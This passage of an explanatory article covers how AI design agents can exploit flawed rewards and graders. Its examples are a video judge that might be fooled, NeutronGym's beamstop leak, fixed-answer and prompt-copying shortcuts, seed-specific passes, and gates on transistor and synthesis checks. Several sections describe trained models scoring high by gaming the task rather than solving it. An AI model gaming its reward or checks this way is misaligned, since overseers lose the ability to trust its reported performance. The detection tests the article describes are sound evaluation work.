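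The best of the ten models they tested, all from 2025, was DeepSeek-R1. Its programs ran 99.7% of the time, and 21.5% showed the right scene. Current models would presumably score higher, but the training experiment is still informative. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on correct examples, then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for a fully correct video and 0 for anything else:

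| Stage | Runs | Renders | Plays | Correct | Correct among playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | n/a |
| Fine-tuned | 93.8% | 87.1% | 30.0% | 4.4% | 15% |
| After GRPO | 99.1% | 98.1% | 81.5% | 11.1% | 14% |

The last column divides accuracy by the playable rate. GRPO more than doubled the accuracy, but a playable video was no more likely to be correct than before. The small model seems to have learned mainly how to produce a video that plays, even though the reward paid only for correct scenes. (Harder scenes may have become playable along the way, which would hide some improvement.)

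A 32-billion-parameter model learned more. Wang and colleagues compared its original, fine-tuned and GRPO versions on the cases where all three had produced a playable video. In those cases, 23% of the original version's videos were correct, compared with 24% of the fine-tuned version's and 44% of the GRPO version's.

The judge is also a proxy, and a model could learn to fool it. Wang and colleagues had three judge models vote during training and used a fourth for the final test. Human reviewers who checked the small model's videos passed 15.8% of its answers after GRPO, while the judge passed 11.1%. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 88.7% of individual verdicts. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of reward hacking.

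The agreement figure is weaker support than it looks. Most videos are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with people on about 81% of the playable ones. A better test is how many of the videos that the judge accepted were wrong. By their figures, people rejected about a fifth of the accepted videos after fine-tuning and about a fifth after GRPO. If the model had learned to fool the judge, that share should have risen. (The calculation assumes that the agreement rates cover playable videos only, as they do in the study's comparison of judges.)

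That comparison also shows the value of running the code. Of 2,136 playable videos, the video judge accepted 721, and people disagreed with 108 of those (15%). The same model, reading only the code, accepted 428, and people disagreed with 162 (38%). It also rejected 499 of the 765 videos that people approved. Rendering and watching the videos roughly doubled the time for a training step, from 296 to 579 seconds.

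### Nine failures in one environment

*NeutronGym* lists nine failures from its developers' attempts to exploit its scoring before they trusted it. The clearest involves an instrument that anyone could build.

In small-angle scattering, two pinholes narrow a neutron beam before it reaches a sample. A detector behind the sample records the neutrons that the sample deflects, and a small plate called a beamstop blocks those that go straight through. The agent could change only the pinholes' radii, and the score was the intensity at the detector. Opening both pinholes fully sent undeflected neutrons past the edge of the beamstop and onto the detector.

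That design passed 8 of 25 test tasks without any model choosing it, once with 11,992 times the target intensity. Leaks of this kind also made up 22 of the 35 best designs stored by the developers' own search. The simulator's results were accurate for all of them. A real detector would also have recorded a very large number of neutrons, but they would have carried no information about the sample.

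An earlier task had the same leak. An upper limit on the width of the detector pattern did not help, because the direct beam lands near the centre and makes the pattern narrower. The developers instead set both a lower and an upper limit on the width, and for the generated tasks they added a geometric check that rejects leaking designs before simulation.

Two errors in the evaluation counted against good designs. First, the grader identified an instrument's detector by the number of neutrons it recorded, so it sometimes graded a monitor that an agent had added for diagnosis instead. As a result, correct instruments from two models failed in three cases out of six. The second error was the false alarm, mentioned earlier, from the physical limit on beam intensity.

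The developers' tools caused two more failures. An optimiser did not enforce its limits, so a width grew to 2.1 metres. The developers also set a target from the best of 30 noisy simulations, and the same design missed that target in a new simulation. The last three failures were in the tasks themselves.

### Tasks that need no designing

In an early version of *NeutronGym*, one fixed design solved 52.3% of the guide tasks, and another solved 51.0% of the scattering tasks. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on its own successful moves seemed to help on the guide tasks until the developers noticed that its success rate was 52.3%, the same as submitting the fixed guide design every time.

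The developers then gave every task its own limits and starting design. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate from 18.0% to 98.7%, compared with 77.3% for the untrained Qwen3-32B, so the model appeared to have learned optics.

However, the task was to get as many neutrons as possible through the guide without exceeding two limits, and the prompt stated both. The best designs lay right at the limits. A rule that copied them out of the prompt, with no model and no simulation, passed 96.3% of the tasks. On the 150 tasks where the developers compared the two directly, the trained model solved 149 and the rule solved 147. (The run also used feedback with a wrong label, which the developers later corrected without repeating the training.)

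The model may still have learned some optics, but its score can't show it, because the score is 80.7 points higher than the untrained model's but only 2.4 points higher than the copying rule's.

*NeutronGym* now accepts a family of tasks only after tests that involve no language model:

- **Fixed answers.** A program tries many single designs, each on every task. The family fails if the best of them might pass more than 20% of tasks, judged by the upper end of a confidence interval.
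- **Rules that read the prompt.** The family fails if a rule can succeed by copying numbers. A rule that calculates the answer from the laws of optics does not disqualify a family, because it uses the knowledge that the task is meant to test. The developers report its score for comparison.
- **Swapped solutions.** Where each task has a hidden solution, the program applies that solution to all the other tasks.

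These tests can give wrong answers if they are done carelessly. A search that tried only five values for each parameter found no fixed design that passed more than 12% of the scattering tasks, but a design between those values passed 51%. Testing on too few tasks overestimates the pass rate, because the best of several hundred candidates is partly lucky. For the repaired guide tasks, the best fixed design passed 20% of 25 tasks but only 13.3% of 150.

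The guide-matching tasks from the experiment on partial credit resulted from this process. Their targets come from a hidden design, so copying from the prompt doesn't help. The pass rate is 4.0% for the best fixed answer, 27.7% for an optics formula and 76.7% for the trained model. That 76.7% is much better evidence of design ability than the higher 98.7%.

The developers tested that trained model on the rejected guide tasks. It solved 34.0%, compared with 18.0% for the untrained model and 96.3% for the copying rule, so on a flawed task a simple trick can beat a model that has learned something useful.

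### What these tests miss

A fixed-answer test can miss a shortcut that works for a whole class of designs. In one family of tasks, the agent must match the range of wavelengths transmitted by a hidden bender, a curved guide that lets long wavelengths through and blocks short ones. In the first version, no fixed design passed more than 10.7% of the tasks, which was well below the limit.

In 24.7% of those tasks, though, the hidden bender blocked nothing. The targets described only the neutron source, so any sufficiently transparent bender would match them. Many designs could exploit this, and none passed often enough to be flagged.

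The developers found the problem by counting the distinct designs a trained model had used. Its 141 successes contained only 42 distinct designs, one of which appeared 17 times. On the guide-matching tasks, 225 of 230 designs were distinct. The developers then required every hidden bender to block between 25% and 85% of the incoming range.

Repetition alone would not have proved there was a problem. The repaired bender tasks produced even more of it, with 63 distinct designs in 227 successes, but this turned out to be harmless because both targets follow from a single cutoff wavelength, so the tasks naturally have similar solutions. Somebody had to examine the repeated designs to find out why they succeeded. *NeutronGym* describes a general test for such classes as an open problem.

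### Passing with one random seed

A design can also work in the graded simulation but fail when rerun with a different random seed. *NeutronGym* grades each task with a fixed seed, so a design can pass because it suits that particular sample of neutrons.

The developers regraded the 230 guide-matching designs that had passed, using three new seeds for each. Of these designs, 80% passed all three times and 5% failed all three times. Overall, 88% of the re-runs passed. Most of the failures were just outside the 5% tolerance, so the designs were marginal rather than completely wrong.

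Suppose a beam is actually 4.5% off its target, and each test result includes random noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The beam passes a single test 69% of the time, but three in a row only 33% of the time. A beam that is actually 2% off passes practically every test.

If a task counted as solved only when its design passed under the original seed and all three new ones, the trained model's success rate would fall from 76.7% to about 61%. That figure is fair for an engineer who needs a dependable design, but it is too low as an estimate of the model's average performance, because the developers did not re-grade the failures, some of which must have been bad luck.

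One simulation takes about 33 milliseconds, so the remedy's 690 re-runs would take about 23 seconds of computing. Setting a target stricter than the real requirement also helps, as it did with the bracket's wall. When the developers cut the tolerance to 2%, the trained model still solved 67.0% of the tasks, while the untrained one dropped to 3.7%.

### The same task with different transistor models

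Rerunning the simulation with a new random seed cannot expose an error that occurs in every run, such as the one behind the solar slivers. To find such an error, the engineer has to change the physics model.

Xu and colleagues did this with SLIC, their model for adjusting amplifier circuits. They trained it on public transistor models, which simplify how real transistors behave, and then tested it with a commercial process kit from the chip manufacturer TSMC. Both describe 65-nanometre technology. These are the results for SLIC-Random, the version behind the main results reported earlier, on identical tasks with eight turns:

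| Circuits | Public models | Commercial kit |
|---|---|---|
| Known types | 86.9% | 55.8% |
| New types | 70.6% | 49.9% |

SLIC designed every circuit again with feedback from the commercial kit, so the large drop does not mean that a third of the finished circuits stopped working. Xu and colleagues had chosen the performance targets using the public models. The commercial transistors involve different trade-offs, so some sets of targets may be much harder to meet with them. The study does not test finished circuits moved to the commercial kit without changes, which would probably do worse because they would not be adapted to the new transistors.

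The executability check also changed. Training allowed transistors as narrow as 45 nanometres, but the commercial kit requires at least 120, so a circuit with a transistor 100 nanometres wide would pass the check in training and fail it with the kit.

Another version, SLIC-Softmax, held up better when Xu and colleagues moved it between public models. It solved 72.6% of tasks with new circuit types at 65 nanometres, and 61.9% to 71.0% at five other sizes between 22 and 130 nanometres. Although the two versions are not directly comparable, the results suggest that testing on several simplified models can overestimate performance on a commercial one.

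Designing with some margin is a possible remedy. SLIC gives a bonus for beating its targets, which Xu and colleagues expect to make circuits more robust. In a comparison on the public models, the bonus raised success on new circuit types by 12.1 points, but they did not measure its effect with the commercial kit.

Designs that succeed with the kit have also succeeded only in simulation. The tests don't cover variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature, or the physical layout of the circuit. An amplifier that meets its targets at one voltage and temperature may miss them at a higher temperature.

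### Whether a chemist can make the molecule

A molecular design is executable if a chemist can make the molecule, but programs can only estimate whether this is possible. A synthetic accessibility score gives a quick estimate based on the molecule's structure, for example its complexity and the fragments it contains. A route search is slower and looks for a complete series of reactions starting from commercially available chemicals.

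The quick score depends only on what the molecule looks like. If it is used as a gate, an agent that optimises against it can drift towards molecules that look simple but have no workable synthesis. A route search at least returns a proposed route that a chemist can read and criticise.

In *RetroAgent*, Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to carry out such searches. The agent receives a target molecule and works backwards from it, rather than designing molecules itself. A separate model suggests reactions that could produce the target. If a reaction needs an ingredient that is not among about 23 million purchasable chemicals, the agent looks for a way to make that ingredient too. The search succeeds when every starting ingredient in the route can be bought.

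The share of molecules with a route depends heavily on how long the agent may search. The budget is the number of times it can ask for suggested reactions:

| Budget | 190 molecules with known routes | 1,000 drug-like molecules |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.4% | 76.4% |
| 100 | 70.5% | 79.6% |
| 200 | 78.6% | 82.0% |
| 500 | 85.1% | 84.4% |

The middle column is more revealing for a gate because each of those 190 molecules has a reference route, so every failure comes from the search. A gate with a budget of 50 would reject 42% of them, and even a budget of 500 would reject 15%. The search method matters too, since an older one, PDVN, found routes for 92.1% at the largest budget. The drug-like molecules have no reference routes, so nobody can tell whether the remaining 15.6% are impossible to make or just need a longer search.

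A gate can also wrongly accept a molecule, because a suggested reaction can match patterns from recorded chemistry and still fail in the lab. If each step of a six-step route has a 90% chance of working, the whole route works only 53% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues chose not to use two versions of the reaction model from earlier work because those versions may suggest chemically unrealistic reactions. This was sensible, because their agent earns a positive reward only for a complete route. An impossible reaction that leads straight to cheap ingredients would be a shortcut to that reward, much like the missing approval step in the medical-device plan.

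In an average run, the agent found a shorter route than the reference for about 38 of the 190 molecules. Some of these routes may be real improvements, but others may depend on reactions that would not work. Zhu and colleagues report no laboratory tests that would show which are which.

The agent's tool use hints at the relative value of quick scores and route searches, although the study does not measure how often the two disagree. At the start of training, about 11% of the agent's calls were to chemistry tools, including one for synthetic accessibility. Within ten training steps, that share had fallen almost to zero. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent no longer needed these tools because each proposed reaction already listed which ingredients were for sale.

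An engineer could use a quick score to discard the least promising molecules, search for routes to the rest, and ask a chemist to read the routes for the finalists. A gate that treated "no route found" as "impossible" would be a mistake. It would steer the agent towards molecules whose routes are easy to find, and give a score of zero to an unusual molecule with a difficult but workable synthesis.
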